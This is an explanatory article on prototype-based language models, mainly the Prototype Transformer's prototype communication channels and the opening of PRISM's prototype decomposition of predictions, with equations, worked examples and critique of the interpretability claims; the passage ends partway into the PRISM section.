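# Prototype-based language models: do learned concept vectors make a model's internal roles readable, and at what cost?

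## Attention, hidden vectors and the two meanings of "prototype"

A prototype-based language model runs part of its computation through prototypes, which are trained vectors that the model compares with its internal states as it processes a text. After training, many of these vectors respond to something a person would recognise, such as dates, countries or words for women. Ordinary language models have few parts with such clear roles, which makes it hard to find out why a model produced a given sentence, or to correct the model without retraining it. Prototypes are an attempt to build in parts whose roles people can read from the start.

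Two such designs appeared in 2026. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtoT, which uses prototypes to replace the mechanism that normally carries information from one word to another. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling), which keeps that mechanism but changes the last step so that each prediction is a sum of a few prototypes plus a remainder. Both are small by current standards. The largest PRISM has 1.6 billion parameters, and the largest ProtoT was trained on a sample of about 250 million words and word pieces.

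### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all well-known language models are transformers, and both prototype designs keep most of the transformer's parts. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (16,000 tokens in ProtoT). Its only task is next-token prediction, which means assigning every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

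The model represents each token as a hidden vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Self-attention moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately by multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a simple non-linear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Each part adds its output to the vector, and the running total for a token is called its residual stream. This is unrelated to the "residual" in PRISM, which is the remainder mentioned above.

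Self-attention works as follows. Three trained matrices turn each token's vector into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $i$, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, scales the results by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and turns them into weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

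The output $y_i$ is a weighted average of the values, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight of token $j$. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

After the last layer, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary turns the final hidden vector into a score per token. The same normalising step (the softmax) then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

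The standard measure of how well a language model predicts text is perplexity. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then raising $e$ to that average. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a blind guess among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, but perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same vocabulary. Ley and colleagues mostly report the average itself, which is called the cross-entropy. Their models typically have a cross-entropy of 1.25 on simple children's stories, which is a perplexity of about 3.5.

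### Why the insides resist reading

Two studies found that attention weights do not reliably explain a model's output. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and each belongs to a position in the text, so it is easy to shade the words by weight and take the darkest as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined a classifier that judged a film review negative with heavy attention on the word "waste". With the rest of the model held fixed, a very different set of weights, which favoured "was", gave the same output to two decimal places, so the two sets cannot both be the reason for it. Jain and Wallace also compared the weights with a gradient-based measure of importance, meaning how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word. The rank correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.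 Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also altered the weights in trained classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention predicts importance, but too noisily to rely on.

Most of this debate, however, concerned BiLSTM classifiers, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. These are an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and has a single attention mechanism. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that the experiments did not rule out attention as an explanation in every case, and proposed tests for when it might serve as one. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word on its own, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This suggests that a weight on a position can be read as a weight on the word there only if the vector at that position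 still represents that word. If so, transformers should have the same problem, because from the second layer on, every vector already mixes information from several words.

They do seem to have it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, took four current transformers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranked tokens by several measures of importance, deleted the top-ranked ones from the attention computation and watched the perplexity. Raw attention weights picked out the tokens that mattered worse than any of the other three measures. The best measure was the share of the output $o_i$ that a token really supplies:

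$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix. Attention is only the first of the three factors. If a token has an attention weight of 0.6, but its value vector is a tenth as long as the output and nearly perpendicular to it (a cosine of 0.2), the token contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about one per cent of the output.

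Such mismatches are routine at the start of a text. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, report that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads, though it carries next to no meaning. The common explanation is the normalisation: the weights have to sum to 1, so a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere. Cunningham and Cirone kept these "sink" tokens out of their main deletion test, so the poor showing of attention there has some other source. (They also argue that sinks do real work, by damping the weak signals that other tokens add up to. So even "high attention, no effect" would be too simple.)

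Even a perfect account of which token fed which would not show what the hidden vectors represent. Models commonly store several features in overlapping directions, so a single number in a vector, or even a single direction, may not stand for just one thing. This is called superposition, a term that Yordanov and colleagues take from work by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, so a model that uses only a few features at a time can store thousands with little interference. Superposition makes the model harder to interpret, because a single unit may respond to, say, both legal citations and Korean place names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

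The usual remedy is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the hidden vectors of a finished model. The SAE expands each vector into a much longer list of numbers, lets only a few of them be nonzero, and rebuilds the original vector from those few. Each entry in the list is a feature with its own direction, and researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is most active. Ley and colleagues trained an SAE for comparison that had 16,384 features, with about 32 active for any token.

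SAEs separate many overlapping features, but the vector they rebuild is only approximate. When Ley and colleagues substituted it for the final hidden vector of an ordinary model trained on children's stories, cross-entropy rose by 0.47, which multiplies perplexity by 1.6. The features also belong to the SAE and not to the model under study, which is an old worry about after-the-fact methods in general. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) warned in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that such methods can easily yield several convincing but conflicting explanations of one decision, none of them the true reason.

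### Prototypes as classifiers

Their alternative was a network whose explanation is a step in its own arithmetic. Li and colleagues worked with handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image to 40 numbers, and the network measures the squared distance from that code to each of 15 prototype vectors. A weighted sum of those distances decides the digit. An image counts as a 3 because it lies close to a prototypical 3, and a decoder can draw that prototype for inspection. Two extra penalties during training keep the prototypes honest. For prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$ and encoded training examples $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$ they are

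$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} \min_i \lVert p_j - f(x_i) \rVert^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \min_j \lVert f(x_i) - p_j \rVert^2$$

$R_1$ pulls every prototype towards at least one real example, and $R_2$ pulls every example towards at least one prototype. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for a comparable ordinary network, so legibility reduced accuracy very little on this easy task. PRISM has terms similar to $R_1$ and $R_2$.

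In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) used prototypes that represent parts of images instead of whole images. Their network gives each of 200 bird species ten prototypes. During training, it replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from that species' training photographs, so the prototype can be shown as a crop of a photograph. For one photo of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity score was 3.954 for that species' head prototype and 1.447 for the Brewer's sparrow head prototype. The network adds up such scores to classify the photo.

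Prototype methods were next applied to text, usually by adding a prototype layer to a pretrained language model. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) added 20 prototypes to BART, a transformer from 2019, to detect propaganda in news sentences. One prototype represented the absence of propaganda, since harmless sentences have no telltale features. The system matched plain BART, scoring 0.75 on a measure that averages performance over both classes. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, 2020) presented ProtoryNet, which matches each sentence of a document to its nearest prototype and feeds the resulting sequence to a recurrent network. About 20 prototypes were enough on every dataset. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) used more prototypes, sometimes 1,000 or more, on several pretrained models and stayed close to the original models' accuracy,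 with 95.2% against 94.9% on one sentiment test.

None of these systems could write a sentence, because each only chooses among a few classes, once per text. ProtoTEx needs only 40 weights to connect 20 prototypes to two classes. A language model has to choose from its whole vocabulary at every position. Ley and colleagues consider the naive extension, in which each prototype has its own weight for every token in the vocabulary. With the 16,384 prototypes of their larger models and a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens, this would take roughly 820 million weights, about half the size of their biggest model, and every prediction would use all of them. PRISM avoids these extra weights by placing its prototypes among the hidden vectors and reusing the model's existing output matrix.

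Exemplars also suit text less well than they suit photographs of birds. A photograph of a sparrow has one correct label, while a sentence that breaks off at "in San" can continue with Francisco, Diego or Antonio. Ley and colleagues give this as their reason for not following Chen and colleagues, who replaced each prototype with a single training example.

### Two things called a prototype

Li and colleagues complained in 2017 that the word "prototype" was "overloaded". They required a prototype to be very close to a real training example, while in other branches of machine learning it was an average that need not resemble any particular example. The meanings differ even more in the two 2026 designs.

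In ProtoT, each prototype controls a communication channel that holds a running average of past tokens. Similarity to the prototype determines how much each token adds to the average and how much a later token takes from it. Each layer has 32 of these channels in place of attention. No term in the training objective keeps a prototype close to any training passage. Yordanov and colleagues still expect recognisable roles to form, because a channel that averages unrelated meanings blurs them, so the model predicts better if each channel specialises.

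In PRISM, a prototype is the centre of a cluster of similar training examples. It lies in the same space as the last layer's hidden vectors, and the clustering penalties keep it close to vectors that real text produces. When active, it makes certain tokens more likely and others less likely.

In the PRISM paper, Ley and colleagues note that some recent models, citing ProtoT, use "prototype" for "learned latent communication channels rather than exemplar-grounded units", and they place their own work in the older, case-based tradition. The two kinds are easy to confuse because their labels look alike. ProtoT has a prototype that responds to words for women, and PRISM has one for bodies of water. The ProtoT prototype carries some information about those words to later positions, whereas the PRISM prototype lies near the hidden states produced by training passages about streams and ponds and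 makes "rivers" and "lakes" more likely. Because the two kinds work differently, evidence that one is legible is not evidence that the other is.

### Four tests of a legible role

A label alone is weak evidence that a vector has a readable role. The role is readable only if a person or another model can name it and the name fits most of what the prototype responds to. Showing real examples of the prototype does not guarantee this. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) observe in *This Looks Like Those* that a single image patch may not show whether the network is matching colour or shape. A polysemantic prototype also does not meet this criterion, because no single name covers what it responds to.

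Changing the prototype should also change the behaviour that its name predicts and leave other behaviour largely unchanged. Attention weights failed this check in the film review, where the explanation changed but the output did not. Text prototypes have done better. Xie and colleagues found that a classifier's confidence fell when they removed the prototypes most similar to the input, and changed relatively little when they removed the least similar.

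The role should also be stable. If a second training run from a different random start produces no similar role, or if rewording the input without changing its meaning makes the model use different prototypes, then the name applies only to that one model or sentence. It might still help people inspect that model, but they couldn't apply what they learned to another.

Last, the prototypes have to cover enough of the computation, because a clear role in a minor part of the model explains little about the whole. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the prototype layer of their text classifier is readable but the pretrained encoder that feeds it remains a black box. The same concern about coverage applies to both newer designs. ProtoT keeps the ordinary feed-forward block in every layer, and PRISM's layers are all ordinary, with prototypes only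 at the output.

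## How the Prototype Transformer passes context through prototype channels

Yordanov and colleagues built ProtoT from LLaMA-3, Meta's openly published design, by replacing only the "mixer", the part of a model that moves information between positions in the text. The largest ProtoT has 12 layers with 32 prototypes each, or 384 in all. Each prototype is a list of 512 numbers, the same length as a token's hidden vector.

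### From the write gate to the read gate

At every layer, each token reads information that earlier tokens wrote to the prototype channels and writes its own for later tokens to read.

ProtoT's write gate takes the dot product of the token's vector with each of the 32 prototypes, and a softmax turns the 32 scores into weights that sum to 1. A token that puts 60% of its weight into one channel therefore has 40% left for the other 31. Self-attention instead applies the softmax over positions, which divides the current token's attention among past tokens.

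In each channel's running average, recent tokens count for more. The read gate then compares the current token with the same 32 prototypes, through an extra trained matrix, and a second softmax decides how much the token takes from each channel. With separate symbols for the two gates, the paper's two equations are

$$y_i = U\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{R} r_{ik}\, m_{ik}\Big), \qquad r_{ik} = \frac{\exp(W(x_i)\cdot P_k/\tau_r)}{\sum_{n=1}^{R}\exp(W(x_i)\cdot P_n/\tau_r)} \tag{1}$$

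$$m_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}, \qquad w_{jk} = \frac{\exp(x_j\cdot P_k/\tau_w)}{\sum_{n=1}^{R}\exp(x_j\cdot P_n/\tau_w)} \tag{2}$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden vector of the token at position $j$, $P_k$ is the $k$-th prototype and $R$ is the number of prototypes. The write weight $w_{jk}$ is the share of token $j$ that goes into channel $k$, the read weight $r_{ik}$ is the share of its input that token $i$ takes from that channel, and $m_{ik}$ is the channel's content when token $i$ reads it. The temperatures $\tau_w$ and $\tau_r$ set how strongly each softmax favours the highest score. The decay $\beta_k$, a trained number between 0 and 1 for each prototype, shrinks a token's contribution a little with every step. The matrices $V$, $W$ and $U$ are also trained. $V$ turns a token's vector into the value written to the channels,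 at half the original width to save computation, and $U$ returns the result to full width.

The denominator in equation 2 is the channel's mass, the total discounted weight of everything written into it so far. Dividing by it turns a sum into an average. The division helped in small test models, where perplexity rose from 94.5 to 97.7 when Yordanov and colleagues left it out. But an average doesn't show how much went into it, so a channel for illnesses has an output just as strong after one faint trace of an illness as after a page about cholera. And because the read weights sum to 1, as in ordinary attention, a token receives something from the past even when nothing there is useful.

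The sums run over $j < i$, so a token never reads itself. Self-attention does allow this, which gives each position a direct path from its own input to its own output. Yordanov and colleagues removed the path so that the channels would have to carry information from earlier positions. (A token's own vector isn't lost, since it stays in the residual stream.)

For each channel, the model stores one weighted sum and one mass, so it doesn't need to keep the past tokens. After processing each token, it adds the token's contribution to both and multiplies both by $\beta_k$. In the largest ProtoT, each layer stores 32 vectors of 256 numbers and 32 masses, however long the text is.

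In the bottom two layers, the mixer also uses a convolution to blend each token's value with those of the four tokens before it, so that short phrases can enter a channel as a unit. In every layer, a single trained number called the alpha gate multiplies the mixer's output before it joins the residual stream. The gate starts at 1, and Yordanov and colleagues use it mainly as a diagnostic. If it drops quickly during training, the mixer in that layer is probably contributing little.

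### Two prototypes and three past tokens

Suppose a layer has only two prototypes. Prototype A responds to words for women and has a decay of 0.9. Prototype B responds to places and has a decay of 0.5. The text so far is "queen visited Norway", and the layer is about to read from the prototype channels for the fourth token, "because".

The model first computes the write weights. If the vector for "queen" has a score of 2.2 with A and 0 with B, the softmax gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose "visited" gets 0.5 and 0.5, and "Norway" gets 0.2 and 0.8.

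"Queen" is three steps back, so its weight in channel A is 0.9³ × 0.9 = 0.656. The weight of "visited" is 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405, and the weight of "Norway" is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. These weights add up to a mass of 1.241. Dividing each weight by the mass gives that token's share of the average, which is 0.53 for "queen". Channel B works the same way, with a mass of 0.5375, and "queen" has a share of 0.02 there. If "because" reads 80% from A and 20% from B, the final weight of "queen" is 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.43.

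| Past token | Steps back | Written to A | Written to B | Share of A | Share of B | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| visited | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Norway | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The next word is probably "she", so it would help the model to concentrate on "queen". But even if "because" read only from channel A, the share for "queen" would be only 0.53. The rest of that channel comes from "visited" and "Norway", and the model fixed their amounts when it processed those two words, before it reached "because".

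### The implied attention map

The last column of the table is a row of attention weights in all but name. Writing $M_{ik}$ for the mass of channel $k$ when token $i$ reads it, and substituting equation 2 into equation 1, the weight of past token $j$ on token $i$ is

$$A_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \frac{r_{ik}\,\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}}{M_{ik}}, \qquad y_i = U\Big(\sum_{j<i} A_{ij}\,V(x_j)\Big)$$

Each row of ProtoT's attention map sums to 1, because the shares of the past tokens within any channel sum to 1 after division by $M_{ik}$, and the read weights over the channels also sum to 1. The map can therefore be drawn like any other attention map, although it is built from only 32 patterns. ProtoT has one map per layer, while the LLaMA model that Yordanov and colleagues trained for comparison has four, one for each head.

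To see why, split the decay $\beta_k^{\,i-j}$ into $\beta_k^{\,i}$ times $\beta_k^{-j}$:

$$A_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \Big(\frac{r_{ik}\,\beta_k^{\,i}}{M_{ik}}\Big)\Big(\beta_k^{-j}\,w_{jk}\Big)$$

The first bracket depends only on the reading token and the second only on the token being read. Before the causal mask sets the weights on present and future tokens to zero, the map is therefore the product of a table with $R$ columns and a table with $R$ rows. Its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to form every row as a weighted sum, is at most $R$, or 32.

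The causal mask can raise the rank of the matrix of weights between tokens. A square matrix of ones has rank 1, but setting every entry above the diagonal to zero makes its rank equal to its side length. The limit of 32 still applies to any block the mask leaves unchanged, such as the weights that tokens after any given point in a text put on tokens before it. That block has rank at most 32 because the later tokens receive information from the earlier ones only through 32 averages.

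This restricts how well a layer can single out one past token. For example, suppose each of 33 later tokens must copy a different one of 33 earlier tokens, with weight 1 on that token and 0 on the rest. Their block of the map would have rank 33, so no single ProtoT layer can produce it. Self-attention can, because exponentiating its raw scores removes the limit on their rank.

Problems can arise with far fewer than 33 tokens. In "born in 1912 and died in 1945", the two years might well have the same write weights. If they do, the decay and the distance between them fix the ratio of their weights in every channel, and the later year always weighs more. No choice of read weights at a later token can reverse that order, even when the year of birth is the relevant one. In self-attention, the later token's query could give more weight to either year.

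These limits apply only to the weights, and the values also carry information. The values for 1912 and 1945 may point in different directions, so that a later part of the model can recover either from their average. In deeper layers, the vector for 1912 may also contain information from "born", and the write gate can then send it to a different channel. A ProtoT with several layers may therefore still retrieve the right year, but partly in ways that the prototypes don't show. Yordanov and colleagues nonetheless suspect a bottleneck in the channels, because their model gains less from longer texts than the models they compare it with.

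### How long a channel remembers

Each channel has a fixed decay, which Yordanov and colleagues express as a half-life, the number of tokens after which a past token's weight has halved:

$$H_k = -\frac{\ln 2}{\ln \beta_k}$$

In the example, decays of 0.9 and 0.5 give half-lives of 6.6 tokens and 1 token. In a summary for ICML 2026, Yordanov and colleagues write that prototypes pass context "across short and long ranges". Based on the half-lives they measured, the long ranges are about the length of a sentence. A quarter of the prototypes have half-lives of 7.8 tokens or less, and another quarter have half-lives above 13.4 tokens.

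A channel with a half-life of $H$ tokens keeps $2^{-100/H}$ of a token's original weight after 100 tokens. This is about 0.014% at a half-life of 7.8 and about 0.57% at 13.4, where the top quarter of prototypes begins. At least three quarters of the prototypes therefore keep less than 1% of a token's weight after 100 tokens, though some in the top quarter may keep more. The training documents average 694 tokens.

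An old token can still contribute to a channel's average after its weight has faded, because the model divides by the channel's mass, which fades at the same rate. If nothing else enters the channel, the average never changes. The old token's share therefore depends on how much later tokens add. Suppose a token entered a channel a hundred tokens ago with a write weight of 0.9, and the half-life is 13.4 tokens. If every later token entered with an even weight of 1/32, the old token now makes up 0.9% of the average. If every later token entered with a weight of only 0.001, it still makes up 21%. A channel can thus retain a token for a long time only if the write gate keeps almost everything else out, and the gate can't exclude later tokens completely because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero.

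At the other extreme, some half-lives are a fraction of a token. One prototype in layer 8 has a half-life of 0.14, or a decay of about 0.007. If all tokens have similar write weights, the previous token makes up over 99% of that channel's average. The channel in effect copies the previous token, so a name based on what the prototype responds to would miss most of what the channel does. A prototype in layer 10 has a half-life of 0.51, which puts the previous token's share at about 74%.

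Yordanov and colleagues also tested whether prototypes with short half-lives respond to local, word-level patterns. For each prototype, they took the tokens that activated it most and measured how many were repeats. One prototype with a half-life of 5 tokens responded to clusters such as "in the" and "of the" and had a repetition score of 0.73. Another, with a half-life of 12, responded to phrases about change, such as "converted into" and "adaptation of", and scored 0.25. Across all prototypes, the link is much weaker than this pair suggests, with a rank correlation of −0.22 between half-life and repetition score. When the prototypes are divided into quarters from shortest to longest half-life, the mean scores are 0.41, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.27, so only the quarter with the longest half-lives scores clearly lower than the rest. Repetition is also only a rough measure of locality, because a channel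 devoted to a single disease would be very repetitive without being local.

(There is a small puzzle in these figures. The reported p-value of 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is what a correlation of this size gives with about 768 prototypes, and the largest model has 384. The quartiles may come from a version with 64 prototypes per layer, or from two models taken together.)

### Does sharing a channel force it to specialise?

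The training objective doesn't reward a prototype for having a clear meaning, so the Prototype Transformer relies on the bottleneck and on the harm to performance when meanings that share a channel are blurred. The architecture helps in one way, because each prototype has its own softmax score and its own decay, which makes its channel a real unit of the computation. Replacing two channels with two mixtures of them would change the model.

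The bottleneck pushes channels to specialise, but the model can relieve that pressure in several ways without giving channels roles a person could name. Blurring two meanings does harm only when they occur close together in the same text. A channel that serves both legal citations and Korean place names loses almost nothing, because few passages contain both. Even meanings that do occur together can share a channel if their values lie in different directions of its 256-dimensional space, which is superposition within the channel. Channels may also divide up the vocabulary in a way that helps the model but has no meaning to a person, since even a random sorting into 32 groups would keep many words from being averaged together.

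Work on images shows that competition alone doesn't produce lasting roles. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, use a softmax over a small set of "slots", much like ProtoT's write gate, to divide a picture among them. *When Slots Compete* (2026) describes this softmax as encouraging slots to specialise in distinct regions or objects, but the specialisation lasts for only one picture. The slots start as random draws from one shared distribution, so any slot can take any object, and a slot that holds a red cube in one picture may hold a blue ball in the next. Locatello and colleagues count it as an advantage that no slot settles on one type of object. ProtoT's prototypes can have lasting roles because each has its own parameters, which stay fixed after training.

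A prototype with a lasting role may still have a channel that carries mostly unrelated content. Suppose one token in fifty is a word for a woman, and the write gate puts half of each such word into one channel, along with 2% of every other token. Ignoring decay, fifty tokens add 0.5 from the word for a woman and 49 × 0.02 = 0.98 from the other tokens. About two thirds of the channel's average then has nothing to do with women, although a list of the prototype's strongest activations would show only words for women. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that some prototypes remain polysemantic.

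Routing can go wrong in the bottom layer, layer 0. Its alpha gate fell sharply during training, so Yordanov and colleagues added three fixes: the convolution, a starting temperature of 3.0 instead of 1.0, and shared routing, in which the read gate reuses the write gate's weights. They then removed the fixes to measure each one's effect in a six-layer model trained for three epochs with a single random seed.

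| Layer 0 | Perplexity | Alpha gate | Top prototype's share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fixes | 133.3 | 0.67 | 7.9% | 0.034 |
| No shared routing | 133.4 | 0.66 | 8.2% | 0.064 |
| Temperature starts at 1.0 | 133.6 | 0.65 | 8.8% | 0.035 |
| No convolution | 145.7 | 0.35 | 17.7% | 0.097 |
| No fixes | 149.9 | 0.26 | 37.3% | 0.243 |

Yordanov and colleagues write that without the fixes, "a single hub" took 37% of the mass, compared with the 3.1% each of the 32 prototypes would get in an even split. The Gini coefficients in the last column make this reading doubtful. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 for an even split to nearly 1 when one prototype gets everything. If one of 32 prototypes took 37.3% of the total, the coefficient would be at least 0.34, even with the other 31 equal, but the table has 0.243. Three other rows have the same mismatch. Both columns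 make sense if the share is an average over tokens, so that a typical token put 37% of its weight into its top channel but the top channel differed between tokens. In that case, the routing became more selective as well as more uneven, but did not quite collapse.

The alpha gate fell to 0.26 and perplexity rose by 16.6 points, which still shows that something went wrong, although a low alpha gate isn't proof by itself because the matrix $U$ could grow to compensate. The convolution accounts for most of both changes. It also gives the layer direct information about short phrases, so perplexity would probably rise without it even if the routing still worked. The temperature had little effect. The paper's description of it is confusing because it calls 3.0 the "sharper" setting, but equation 1 divides by the temperature, so a higher value should flatten the softmax.

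In the repaired layer, with all three fixes, the top share is only 7.9%, so the routing is fairly even and the channels average much the same tokens. A prototype's name there would describe a slight preference. Yordanov and colleagues report that routing becomes more concentrated with depth in their largest model, which suggests that names fit better in the upper layers.

### Reading one token early

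Yordanov and colleagues plotted both gates along a text and found that reading from a channel peaks one token before writing to it. In the phrase "type of fall protection systems", a prototype in layer 4 has its read peak at "fall" and its write peak at "protection". They call this "predict-and-consolidate" behaviour, in which the read gate fetches what will probably be relevant to the next word and the write gate then stores the word that arrives.

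We would expect this shift from the model's task. At "fall", the model has to predict "protection", so context about safety equipment helps most there. The word "protection" itself becomes available for writing one step later. The matrix $W$ lets the read and write gates differ, so a token can read from a channel it writes very little to. The shift can't occur in layer 0, where the fixes removed $W$ and tied the gates together.

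Prototypes are named after the tokens that the write gate puts into a channel, but the channel affects the output mostly at the positions just before such tokens. If both observations hold in general, the role of a "protection" prototype is to help predict words like "protection" from related words earlier in the text. The evidence for where a channel affects the output is weaker than the evidence for the names. It comes from a subset of prototypes, examined on the sequences that activated them most strongly, and the paper describes the pattern as consistent without measuring how often it occurs.

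### Earlier models with a fixed number of slots

Most of ProtoT's several relatives were built to process long texts more efficiently, and comparing them with ProtoT shows which of its features matter for legibility. Yordanov and colleagues discuss the Perceiver, a family of models that compresses its input into a fixed set of latent vectors and then runs an ordinary transformer on them. The latent vectors exchange information with one another, so the content of one soon depends on all the others. ProtoT's channels don't interact within a layer, and their contents are combined only when a token reads them.

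ProtoT closely fits the pattern of linear attention. As *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains, linear attention replaces the exponential of the query–key product with a simpler product of features, one set computed from the query and one from the key. This lets a model summarise the past in a fixed amount of memory. In ProtoT, the 32 read weights are the query's features and the 32 write weights are the key's, but each feature also has its own decay and its own division by mass. Any linear attention with 32 features has the same limit on rank before the mask, so the limit is not specific to prototypes.

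The closest relative, which Yordanov and colleagues don't cite, is *ABC* (Attention with Bounded-memory Control; Peng, Kasai and colleagues, 2021), which gives a transformer a fixed number of memory slots. In its learned version, each slot has a trained vector, called a "pseudo-query", whose dot product with a token determines how much of the token enters the slot. A prototype does the same job at ProtoT's write gate. However, ABC has no softmax over slots, so a token can enter every slot at full strength. It instead divides each new token's write strength by the total write strength of all tokens so far. *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that under this rule the first token always has full strength in every slot, later tokens have less and less effect, and nothing fades. ProtoT avoids this problem because its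 decay favours recent tokens and it divides by the mass only when a token reads.

Gated Slot Attention, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, adds forgetting to ABC. The model uses each new token to compute how much of each slot's old content to keep, so some tokens can wipe a slot while others leave it untouched. In ProtoT, the rate of forgetting is the same for every token. A single half-life can therefore describe a prototype's memory, but a channel can't keep a name for longer just because the name is important.

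Reading differs even more. In ABC and Gated Slot Attention, each slot also stores a key, built up from the keys of the tokens written to it. The model compares the current query with these stored keys, so which queries match a slot depends on the text so far. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps the model locate the right item with a small memory. In ProtoT, the read weights depend only on the current token and the fixed prototypes, not on what the channels hold. A token can take half of its input from a channel for dates even if no date has occurred. Because the prototypes are fixed, a channel can have one name for all texts, but the read gate can't take into account whether the channel holds anything useful.

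Slot memories have worked at larger sizes than ProtoT has reached. With 2.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Gated Slot Attention had a perplexity of 14.8 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.2 for a transformer trained on the same data. But in the later *Gated Slot Attention-2*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the softmax from the reading step so that slots can "contribute independently rather than compete". They also changed the memory update so that the model corrects an association it already holds, whereas ProtoT would add to an average. Both changes are meant to make better use of a small memory. ProtoT's case for legibility depends on the competition that the first change removes, so it isn't obvious that ProtoT could adopt both and keep its channels readable.

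### What the prototypes leave out

The two gates determine how much of each past token reaches a later one, but the information passed on depends on the value $V(x_j)$, which has no prototype or label. In the worked example, a reader can't tell from the final weight of 0.43 on "queen" whether the channel passed on "female", "royal" or just the fact that a noun was there. Cunningham and Cirone's objection to raw attention weights therefore applies to ProtoT's implied map too. Above the bottom layer, the vector at "queen" also contains information that earlier mixers brought from other words.

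Each layer has a single matrix $V$, so every channel receives the same value from a token, and the channels differ only in how much of it they receive. The read gate then adds the 32 channels into one vector before $U$ transforms it. Later layers receive the combined vector, with no marker of which part came through the channel for women and which through the channel for places.

Going by the dimensions of the largest ProtoT, the ordinary feed-forward blocks contain about four fifths of the parameters in its layers, and the prototypes about 0.6%. If the channels carry information about "queen" to the word "because", the feed-forward blocks still have to help turn it into a higher score for "she". The hidden units in these blocks are as likely to be polysemantic as those of any other transformer.

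## How PRISM splits each prediction into prototypes

PRISM uses ordinary transformer layers and adds prototypes only between the final hidden vector and the output matrix. Ley and colleagues examined this step most closely in a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. By default, this model has 1,024 prototypes, each a list of 768 numbers, the same length as a hidden vector.

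### From the final hidden vector to the logits

The model first computes the cosine similarity between the final hidden vector and every prototype. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The model sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the $k$ largest, which means 16 in the TinyStories model. It multiplies each of these active prototypes by its similarity and adds them up. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the residual, which the model adds back before applying the output matrix. In symbols,

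$$a_{t,i} = \max\big(0, \cos(z_t, p_i)\big) \ \text{ if } i \in S_t, \qquad a_{t,i} = 0 \ \text{ otherwise} \tag{3}$$

$$r_t = z_t - \hat z_t, \qquad \text{where } \ \hat z_t = \sum_{i \in S_t} a_{t,i}\, p_i \tag{4}$$

$$\ell_t = W z_t = W r_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} a_{t,i}\,(W p_i) \tag{5}$$

Here $z_t$ is the final hidden vector at position $t$, $p_i$ is the $i$-th prototype, $S_t$ is the set of the $k$ most similar prototypes, $r_t$ is the residual, $W$ is the output matrix and $\ell_t$ are the logits. The product $Wp_i$ is the prototype's logit signature. It has one number per vocabulary token and is the same for every text. The context determines only which signatures enter the sum and how strongly each one counts.

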